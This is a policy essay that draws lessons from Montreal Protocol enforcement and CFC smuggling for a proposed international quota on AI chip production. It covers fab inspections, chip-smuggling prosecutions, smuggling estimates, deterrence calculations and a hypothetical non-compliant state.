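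On enforcement, they have mostly exchanged information about smuggling and reviewed national licensing systems. The secretariat looked at 100 of these systems in 2025 and found that only 70 explicitly required export licences, which the treaty makes mandatory, and only 29 issued a licence for each shipment.

An informal meeting in Nairobi in November 2025 covered licensing, illegal trade, data reporting and training, but its programme did not include the non-compliance procedure.

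## How far does a chip fab resemble a CFC plant?

Illegal producers in China could make CFC-11 unnoticed for years because the process is simple. They reacted carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, two common industrial chemicals, in ordinary chemical equipment. Advanced AI accelerators are far harder to make. A new fab costs around $20 billion and needs machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines. TSMC, the most experienced chipmaker, broke ground on its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there only at the end of 2024.

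Both industries started out concentrated. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when the ozone hole first caused concern. For chips, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories make all the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. He calls this speculative, and it seems to leave out the Chinese fabs that make Huawei's accelerators. A quota that included China would therefore have to cover a few more plants, but probably fewer than ten in total.

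| | CFC plant | Advanced chip fab |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | about 15 companies in the 1980s, more later | TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips |
| Cost and time to build | low enough for illegal operators | about $20 billion, three to four years |
| Equipment | ordinary chemical equipment | lithography machines from a single supplier |
| Main inputs | carbon tetrachloride, hydrogen fluoride | silicon wafers, specialised chemicals, a chip design |
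| Raising output after a cut | Russian plants doubled theirs in two years | a few months, by switching from other chips |
| Trace of production | the gas itself, in the air | none specific to AI chips |

The fab looks easier to control in most of these rows, but not in raising output. Donors paid Russian companies to close their CFC lines permanently, whereas a fab under a quota would stay open because the same lines make processors for phones and laptops. Engineers can switch those lines to accelerators by loading a different set of masks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design, and the wafers take about three months to finish.

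Cheating inside a declared fab would also take up little of its capacity. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100. If half of them worked, 100,000 extra chips would need about 3,300 wafers. TSMC's largest fabs each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so the extra chips would use less than 0.3 per cent of one fab's yearly output. A manager could try to record the extra chips as scrap or as phone chips. But each die has to go to a packaging plant, where workers join it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies make nearly all of that memory, so an inspector could compare their sales with the fab's declared output.

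Air samples revealed the hidden CFC-11, but they would not show that a fab was making AI chips. Fabs release fluorinated gases that monitoring stations can detect, but they use the same gases for every kind of chip. AI chips are easier to detect once they are running. Scher points out that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. This power use could help inspectors find a large data centre, but it would not tell them which fab had exceeded its quota, and by then the chips would already be in use.

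### A suitcase instead of a container

A federal indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) cites an order for 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price. The plug-in card version of the H100 weighs about 1.2 kilograms.

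| | CFC-12, 1997 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per kilogram | $29–44 on the American black market | about $29,000 |
| Cost at source, as a share of that price | 10–15 per cent | about 10 per cent |
| Useful life | escapes as equipment leaks | five years or more |
| Can one unit be told from another? | no | yes, by serial number |
| Substitute for the buyer | another refrigerant, after a refit | none, if the quota covers all accelerators |

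An H100 is worth roughly 660 to 1,000 times as much per kilogram as smuggled CFC-12. A full container of the gas sold for between $470,000 and $720,000, the price of 13 to 20 H100s. That many cards would weigh 16 to 24 kilograms and fit in a suitcase. Most accelerators travel in servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, but a server is still worth 50 to 75 times as much per kilogram as the gas.

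The cost share for the H100 uses an estimate of about $3,300 from the investment bank Raymond James, which covers manufacturing but not design. The ratio of cost to price is therefore similar for the two goods, but different people collect the margin. CFC smugglers bought at the factory price and kept most of the margin, whereas chip smugglers have to pay close to Nvidia's price, so Nvidia keeps most of it. A chip designer and a fab that secretly exceeded a quota together could share all of it. The financial temptation to cheat would thus be greater at the factory than it was for CFCs, and smaller at the border.

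Chips also keep working after the sale. A garage that used up a cylinder of CFC-12 had to buy another, so a cut in production soon reduced use. A cut in chip production would leave every existing accelerator running, and a government that expected a quota could prepare by buying early.

### Did the makers have something else to sell?

CFC manufacturers fought the first proposals for controls. According to the Stimson Center, their opposition weakened once they saw that controls were inevitable, and they began to research alternatives. Companies such as ICI later sold the substitutes, so they gained from a strict ban on CFCs.

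Chipmakers have no equally good replacement. TSMC could fill its lines with phone and laptop processors, but it already sells those. Nvidia could sell gaming chips, but that is a much smaller business. If a treaty exempted chips with built-in limits on how buyers could use them, designers might compete to sell those, but nobody has shown that such limits would hold against a government that owned the chips. The quota would also make chips scarce, so the companies could charge more for each one. Higher prices might make up for a mild cut, but probably not for the growth the companies would give up.

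Substitution also served the Montreal Protocol's purpose, but it could defeat the purpose of a chip quota. When a refrigerator maker replaced CFC-12 with an HFC, the ozone layer benefited. An AI developer that can't get enough chips will look for algorithms that need fewer of them, and if it finds such algorithms, it can build the systems the quota was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such progress to make any fixed limit on computing power outdated, and want an expert panel to lower the limit regularly. The Parties never had this problem with CFCs, since a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever uses it.

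### A phase-out and a standing quota

The CFC limits eventually fell to zero, apart from exemptions, so almost any new CFC-12 on a dealer's shelf was illegal. A fab quota would probably never reach zero, because its supporters want harmless uses of AI chips to continue. Legal and illegal chips would have the same design, come off the same production line and work equally well.

Suppose a quota lets fabs make a million accelerators a year, and they secretly make another 30,000. An inspector who picks one chip at random has about a 3 per cent chance of picking an illegal one, and couldn't recognise it without the fab's records. The closest parallel in the ozone treaty's history is therefore the European HFC quota, under which buyers often can't tell whether their gas is legal. Serial numbers would make illegal chips easier to identify than illegal gas, provided somebody recorded them at the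 fab and checked them later.

A phase-out also becomes easier to police over time, since closed plants tend to stay closed, as Russia's did. Under a standing quota, fabs keep their equipment and staff, so inspectors have to come back every year.

### Demand that falls and demand that grows

Demand for CFCs fell as owners scrapped old equipment, but demand for AI chips has been growing. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The table compares this rate with the earlier assumption that owners scrapped 7 per cent of CFC-12 cars a year.

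| Years after the cap | Cars that need CFC-12 | Yearly demand for AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 93 | 250 |
| 2 | 86 | 625 |
| 3 | 80 | 1,563 |

Growth at that pace may not last, and higher prices would discourage some buyers. But even a quota that froze output at today's level could leave most demand unmet within two years, and the price of smuggled chips would rise with the shortage.

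A freeze would not stop total computing power from growing either. If sales have grown 2.5 times a year and each chip lasts five years, the chips now in use equal about 1.65 years of current sales (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026). After four years of frozen output, every chip in use would have been sold at the frozen level, so the total would equal five years of current sales, about three times the starting total. To hold the total steady from the start, fabs would have to cut production by more than 90 per cent, because so few chips are old enough to need replacing.

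### How do AI chips reach China?

The best evidence on chip smuggling comes from American export controls, which since October 2022 have required a licence to send advanced accelerators to China. The crime is exporting chips without a licence, whereas under the CFC rules it was usually the import. Selling the chips inside China is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers there can advertise openly. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces.

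The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. According to the indictment, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. The servers went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth of servers were sent to China this way in a few weeks in spring 2025 alone.

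The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Before an inspection by the US Commerce Department, a broker and an associate used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moved them to the dummies. Because the serial numbers were genuine, inspectors could not have detected the swap by checking them against a list and would have had to switch the machines on. The broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In another of these cases, prosecutors say, Nvidia's markings were replaced at a Houston warehouse with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

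Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the Southeast Asian buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for its purchases. Epoch AI estimates the shipment at about 80,000 chips. Dividing the 100 megawatts among them gives 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which agrees well with Scher's comparison to a home. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth were no reason for suspicion.

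The same countries also handle a lot of legal trade. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister says most of the rest never physically enter the country. CFC smugglers in Miami likewise hid their goods among legal transit cargo. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 smaller shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

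Another large case, still under investigation, involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US government confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

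### How many chips, and at what price?

Epoch AI has added up the public allegations and estimated how much smuggling remains hidden. Its report quotes two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
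| Epoch AI, allegations only | to end of 2025 | almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | none given |
| Epoch AI, full estimate | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The full estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI reached it by two methods. It scaled up the known cases, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a rate it chose partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the ranges are very wide and both methods rely partly on the same news reports. The estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk are not independent checks either, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

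Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. If the allegations about Megaspeed's missing chips proved false, the total would fall by more than a third.

Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A similar gap pointed to Russian CFCs in Britain. An importer in China has less reason to lie to customs because the import is legal there. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the records cover all servers and countries often disagree about where a shipment in transit came from.

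Mark-ups on smuggled chips are much lower than they were on CFCs. Epoch AI says the chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. According to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, the Financial Times reports sales at several times the retail price. The table applies the break-even rule from the CFC trade, 1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price), and leaves out freight, bribes and penalties.

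| Goods | Resale price ÷ purchase price | Seizure rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One dealer's chips, bought for $180 million | 1.3 | 22% |
| Another dealer's chips, bought for about $50 million | 2.1 | 51% |
| Chips at "several times" retail, taken as 3 | 3 | 67% |
| CFC-12, 1997 | 6.5–10 | 85–90% |

At current mark-ups, a customs service could deter chip smugglers with far fewer seizures than it would need to deter CFC smugglers. Nobody has published a seizure rate for chips, though. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light, but this is often long after the chips have reached a buyer. Chip smugglers can also face heavier penalties than CFC smugglers, since conspiring to break the American export law carries up to 20 years in prison. The American government had charged 17 people in six investigations by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

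These mark-ups exist even though Chinese buyers have other options. Some can import weaker chips legally or buy from Huawei. They can also rent computing power in a foreign data centre, whereas motorists had no way to rent refrigerant. American rules generally allowed such rentals until the Commerce Department tightened them in November 2026, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports. A global quota would limit all these alternatives, so smugglers could probably charge more.

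All the chips in these cases left the fab legally, like the Chinese CFCs of 1996, so they are good evidence about borders and false buyers but hardly any evidence about whether a fab would cheat on a production limit. The closest example is from 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei accelerator, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC suspended shipments to a customer that had ordered a matching chip. The fab had made the die openly for a buyer it accepted, so an inspector who only counted wafers would have missed the problem. The November rule also requires fabs that make chips for other companies to check who owns their customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

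### Was ozone an easy problem?

In a September 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post for the Montreal Protocol's anniversary, Tom Dlal called the treaty one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. One reader replied that it was a poor guide to AI because it was "an example of an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants, a concentrated industry and easy substitutes. Another answered that AI is also concentrated, in a handful of companies that governments could pause fairly easily if they wanted to.

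Supporters of the precedent can point out that controlling CFCs looked harder at the time than it does in hindsight. Manufacturers resisted, and the deadlines became strict only after substitutes improved. The substitutes improved partly because the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. The Stimson Center, which recommends the Protocol as a model for cybersecurity, credits the treaty's mix of aid and trade restrictions with bringing in reluctant states. Chip production also has narrower bottlenecks than CFC production had, and chips carry serial numbers. Scher uses the Protocol and several arms treaties only to argue that governments have done similar things before, and warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be easy.

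The sceptics' case rests mainly on what states and companies would have to give up. Nobody expected CFCs to decide a war or transform an economy, whereas the American government restricts AI chips because of their military value. Scher himself compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it seems to set sales against the value of a company. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $115 billion in the year to January 2025, which is about 12 times the CFC market, or about four times after adjusting for inflation. But investors value Nvidia for the growth they expect, much of which a quota would take away.

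Scher replies that a superintelligent system nobody could control would destroy its owner too, so no government would gain by cheating. That argument would deter only governments that believe it, and he concedes that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way chemical weapons are. By contrast, governments accepted the science on ozone before they accepted the strictest limits.

Sceptics can also point out that CFCs had cheap substitutes, falling demand and little military importance, yet the Protocol still ran into large-scale smuggling, Russia's delay and hidden production in China. Its defenders can answer that it succeeded anyway, because the ozone layer can recover even if a small share of production escapes control. An AI treaty may have less room for error. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled are only 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power,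 but that is about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Those chips could not train one very large model while scattered among hundreds of Chinese buyers, but a government that collected a similar number in one place might be able to.

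## What would this record recommend for enforcing a fab quota?

The Montreal Protocol's enforcement worked best where two governments recorded the same shipment, or where companies had to close a plant before donors paid them in full. It was weakest where the only evidence was a government's own figures. A fab quota could use most of the same instruments but would also need regular inspections of the plants, which the Protocol never required.

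*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements. In its table, two plans include a cap on chip production and three include inspections of fabs, but none includes both. The plans with a cap, by Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues, would track chips through production by means other than inspections.

### Counting chips in two places

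The Protocol counted production and trade together, so countries could not hide a breach through imports or exports. The same formula, production plus imports minus exports, would give the number of new chips that stayed in a country.

This method suits chips better than gas, because each accelerator has a serial number that officials in two countries can compare. But it can't detect chips that a fab leaves out of all its records, as the hidden makers of CFC-11 did with their gas.

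Suppose a country has a quota of 1,000,000 AI chips a year and secretly makes 100,000 more. It declares 1,000,000 produced, 50,000 imported and 700,000 exported, which leaves 350,000 new chips in the country. Inspectors visit its declared data centres and find exactly 350,000, because the extra chips are in a building it never declared.

The materials used are harder to hide. Assume a wafer yields 30 working chips, each accelerator needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging plants ruin 2 per cent of the stacks.

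| | Needed for declared output | Actually used | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 33,300 | 36,700 | 3,300, or under 0.3% of a large fab's yearly output |
| Memory stacks | 6.12 million | 6.73 million | 610,000, or 10% |

The extra wafers would be easy to miss, but an inspector with the memory makers' sales records would see that Varland had bought enough memory for 1.1 million accelerators.

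This check is limited by how precisely inspectors know the packaging loss. If they know it only to within one percentage point, Varland can write off about 60,000 good stacks as scrap, enough for 10,000 accelerators a year. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres of about that size or larger, mainly by their cooling equipment, provided nobody is trying to hide them. The number of chips the error could hide also grows with the quota. At ten million chips a year, a one-point error could hide 100,000, but the number needed to train a dangerous model would not rise and would probably fall as algorithms improve.

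Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that governments could start inspecting fabs, including their inventories, in less than a year. They judge that tracking materials and parts would take one to three years to set up, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. A country with its own memory maker could falsify both the fab's records and the memory maker's, so inspectors would have to work at the memory plants too.

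Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Secret fabs are a smaller worry than secret CFC plants were, since Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a fab for advanced AI chips today.

### Licences that need two governments

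The Protocol doesn't oblige governments to compare their import and export licences. For chips, an export licence could list every serial number and take effect only when the importing government had confirmed the buyer. A Thai official asked to confirm OBON's orders, for example, could have checked whether the company had the data-centre space for the chips.

This works only if both governments want to enforce the rule. China's government has little reason to report chips that are illegal only under American law. If China had signed a quota, an unlicensed chip would count against China's own figures, so its government would at least have to choose between reporting the chip and concealing it.

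Licences also don't cover what happens to chips after delivery. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that American investigators used shipping and payment records to reconstruct recent diversions months or years after they happened. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of who owns each chip and where it is could be ready within a year. Inspectors would then have to check the chips themselves, because smugglers have already moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers.

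If unregistered chips are mixed with legal ones, a small random sample is enough to detect them. If 3 per cent of the chips in a data centre are unregistered, a random check of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But sampling declared sites can't detect chips in an undeclared building.

Barnett therefore wants new chips to stop working unless they securely report their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites two steps in this direction. Nvidia had built location-checking technology by December 2025, and a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals depend on controls inside the chip that are not yet reliable enough for governments to use. A quota that began soon would have to rely on people opening server racks to check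 the chips.

### A committee that can open its own cases

The Implementation Committee's small size helped it work quickly. Victor also credits its years of routine work on missing data, which had given it experience and standing by the time Russia's case arrived. A chip committee could start the same way, by handling overdue reports and mismatched licences.

Self-reporting transfers less well to a fab quota. Russia came forward partly because it wanted money. In the mid-1990s, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund, but governments informally left these debts out of the three countries' non-compliance cases. This made it easier for Russia to come forward, and Victor thinks scrutiny of the debts might have kept the countries from reporting themselves at all.

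A chip producer would need a different reason to admit a breach. Victor suggests a treaty could offer some relief to a country that discusses its problem openly with the committee. Under a quota, a state that declared an excess might only have to make fewer chips later, while one caught by inspectors would also lose access to equipment. Inspectors would need the power to open a case without an accusation from another government, because under the Protocol nobody opened one over China's CFC-11.

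The Parties overrode Russia's objection by treating agreement among everyone else as consensus. That practice would not suit the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China. Excluding the accused government from a decision would leave the accuser as the only judge, while including it would let it block any decision. The council would need either penalties that apply automatically once inspectors confirm certain facts or a wider group of states to decide disputed cases.

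### Aid, trade bans and payment for closed plants

The Protocol's grants gave poorer countries a reason to cooperate. Chip producers don't need grants, but they need machines, memory and chip designs from each other, and a treaty could likewise make access to these conditional on compliance.

The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-Parties led many states to join because those states had no CFC plants and needed suppliers. Most countries likewise have no advanced chip fabs and depend on suppliers. A ban on buying from a producer that broke its quota would be harder to maintain, because its customers would want the extra chips and would have no substitute.

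Paying owners to close plants is the hardest measure to apply to AI chips. Donors paid less than the value of half a year's sales to close Russia's plants. For a line that makes 100,000 accelerators a year at $35,000 each, half a year's sales would be $1.75 billion. The owner might accept less to stop making accelerators, since the line could make phone processors instead, but closing the line would also remove capacity that nobody wanted to limit.

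A payment would make more sense for a plant with few other customers. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. Donors could hold back most of the money until the shutdown is confirmed, as they did in Russia. The effect would probably last. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for advanced AI.

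### What would make overproduction unprofitable?

The break-even formula for smugglers also applies to a company that makes chips beyond its quota. The example uses these assumptions:

- Each extra chip costs $5,000, made up of the $3,300 manufacturing estimate and an assumed $1,700 for concealment.
- It sells for $35,000, the price from the recent indictment, which includes a share of the server.
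- Inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the whole batch before the company sells it.
- If they find it, the company loses the chips and pays a penalty of $35,000 for each one.
- The company has already paid for the design and cares only about average profit.

With c for the cost, s for the price, p for the chance of discovery and f for the penalty per chip, overproduction pays as long as

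(1 − p)s > c + pf, which is the same as p < (s − c)/(s + f)

At the starting values, the expected profit per chip is 0.9 × $35,000 − $5,000 − 0.1 × $35,000 = $23,000. The table shows how this profit changes when one value is changed at a time, and then when all three are changed together.

| Case | Expected profit per chip | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $23,000 | 43% |
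| Chance of discovery doubled to 20% | $16,000 | 43% |
| Penalty doubled to $70,000 | $19,500 | 29% |
| Gap between price and cost halved (price of $20,000) | $9,500 | 27% |
| All three changes | −$3,000 | 17% |

Doubling the chance of discovery cuts the profit twice as much as doubling the penalty, because the company loses its chips more often as well as paying the penalty more often. Better detection also makes it more realistic to set a penalty large enough to remove the profit. At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, that penalty would have to be $265,000 a chip, or $26.5 billion for 100,000 chips. At 20 per cent, $115,000 a chip would be enough.

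Halving the price gap does the most to deter smuggling, but a quota would widen the gap. If scarcity doubled the price to $70,000, the expected profit would rise to $54,500, and inspectors would have to find 62 per cent of such batches. A penalty set as a multiple of the price, like the European HFC fines, would largely solve this problem. If the penalty were five times the price, doubling the price would raise the share of batches inspectors had to find only from 14 to 15.5 per cent.

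In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes random audits and rising penalties to make compliance cheaper than evasion. His scheme covers permits for large training runs, but the method would also suit fabs. Random visits would cost less than permanent inspectors, though Varland could hide extra production between visits unless the memory records revealed it.

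The formula fits a company better than a government, because a government that wants hidden chips for its own use doesn't care about their sale price. If it valued each chip at $500,000, inspectors would need a 65 per cent chance of finding them to deter it, even with a penalty of $265,000. No court could collect that penalty from a major power, so other countries would have to deter it by restricting what they sell it.

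### Varland asks for more time

Suppose instead that Varland is open about its plans. It tells the other governments that it will make 1.4 million accelerators a year for the next three years, although its quota is one million. It says that its fabs expanded before the treaty and that its own data centres need the chips. It asks for three more years and objects in advance to any trade measures.

The committee could begin as it did with Russia, by treating the request as a report of non-compliance. Varland would then have to supply its production records and a plan, and it would have no legal right to the extra time. The other governments might agree on these ceilings:

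| Year | Varland's request | Agreed ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 2 | 1,400,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 3 | 1,400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 to 6, each year | 1,000,000 | 850,000 |

Under these ceilings, Varland could make 450,000 chips more than its quota in the first two years, but would have to make 450,000 fewer than its quota over years four to six. The Protocol's action plans only return a country to its limit. Varland would also have to make up the excess, because chips made in the first year could still be running in the fifth. Until it had done so, the extra chips would have to stay in data centres open to inspectors.

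Varland now argues, as Russia did, that trade measures are a sanction and should come last. The other governments could respond with a measure that only holds Varland to the agreed plan. Memory makers would sell it only enough stacks for 1.3 million accelerators in the first year. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such controls to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before paying workers. Varland could still make every chip in the plan, and nobody would have to prove a breach before the limit applied.

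If it refused the plan, it would stand to lose more.

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | When Varland would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | the Netherlands, home of ASML | after years, since its old machines would still work |
| Spare parts and repairs | the Netherlands and other equipment makers | as machines broke down |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | once its stocks ran out |
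| Advanced packaging, if it had none of its own | mainly Taiwan | almost at once |
| Export sales of 700,000 chips | the importing countries | at once |

The export ban is the easiest penalty to break, though it looks like the heaviest. At a profit of $30,000 a chip, the 400,000 extra chips are worth $12 billion a year to Varland, and its exports earn $21 billion. If Varland couldn't resell the refused chips elsewhere, customers would have to stop about 57 per cent of their purchases before the ban cost it more than the extra production earned. Dozens of governments might have to keep up the ban while their own companies were short of chips. A limit on memory would need only the South Korean and American governments, because the three main memory makers are from those countries.

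### Who could put pressure on a rich producer?

Russia in 1995 was poor and depended on donors to pay for its phase-out. No leading chip producer is in that position. Threats to withhold aid have no effect on a country that receives none, a weakness Victor also saw in the Protocol itself.

Even rich chip producers depend on other countries, however. Taiwan and South Korea need Dutch lithography machines and sell to American chip designers. The United States designs most of the leading accelerators but relies on Taiwan to make them. A producer cut off from a supplier would struggle to replace it quickly, and could lose far more than Russia received in grants.

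This approach would work least well against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold what its fabs and chip designers need, but both depend on it for their security and would probably not dare. The response to an American breach would therefore have to be something Washington cared about more, such as China withdrawing from its own limits. That threat might deter a breach, but carrying it out would end the quota.

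China is a different problem because other governments have less left to take away. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Governments could instead offer to restore some access in return for inspections, much as donors offered Russia money. Barnett advises governments to let chip-making equipment go only to places likely to accept verification, so China would have to admit inspectors before it received the machines. Once China had the machines, other governments would have less influence over it, as donors did with Russia after most of the money had arrived, but they would keep some because China would need spare parts.

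This pressure also gives its target a reason to stop depending on others. Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would end control through the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the next few years. Supply cuts would also come too late against a government that already had the chips it wanted.

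Barnett acknowledges that a treaty would need credible deterrence, and in extreme cases perhaps military force. He expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also act against a violator. The ozone record gives some reason to doubt this. The Parties had accepted strict limits on their own CFCs, yet when the evidence pointed to China they chose studies and quiet cooperation over a formal case. That may have been the better choice for CFC-11, whose damage built up slowly, but it would be a poor response to a hidden cluster that could finish a training run within months.

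### What to settle before the limits start

Governments should agree on the penalties at the same time as the quota, as Victor's account of the Protocol suggests, though some might then refuse to sign. A generous first quota would make firm penalties easier to accept and keep the price gap small while inspectors learned their work.

Carbon trading offers some support for this approach. According to Christoph, the European Union issued too many permits after it launched its market in 2005, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent, though the permits were not the only cause. A loose start would do more harm with chips, because they keep working for years. The generous period would therefore have to be short, and the treaty would have to include the later cuts from the outset.

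The base year also has to be in the past. The Montreal Protocol based developing countries' CFC limits on their consumption in years that were still ahead, so any increase during those years raised their later limits. If governments based a fab quota on future output, chipmakers would have a reason to build as fast as they could.

Every country with advanced fabs should face a limit from the same date, even if the limits differ in size, to avoid the gap in legal supply that CFC smugglers exploited. Letting governments sell quota to each other would also help, because a producer with spare quota could sell it openly at close to the price elsewhere.

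Countries without fabs would still need computing power. The Protocol allowed extra CFC production for developing countries, but some of those CFCs leaked back into Europe. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them computing power through the cloud instead. A guaranteed share of computing power could take the place of an extra production allowance like the Protocol's, and nobody could physically smuggle it. Customers would have to trust the host country not to cut them off, so the treaty would need to include the guarantee.

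Measurement should begin before the quota does, because a large unknown stock of chips would make new cheating hard to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify many of the rest, but think about a million might remain unaccounted for, which is as many as Varland's whole quota for a year.

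Funding for enforcement should not depend on the producers' goodwill. A charge of $100 on each chip, about 0.3 per cent of the price, would raise $100 million a year from a quota of one million, which could pay for fab inspections, satellite images, checks on memory sales and rewards for whistleblowers. Scientists took five years to detect and report the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and Varland could hide half a million accelerators in that time.
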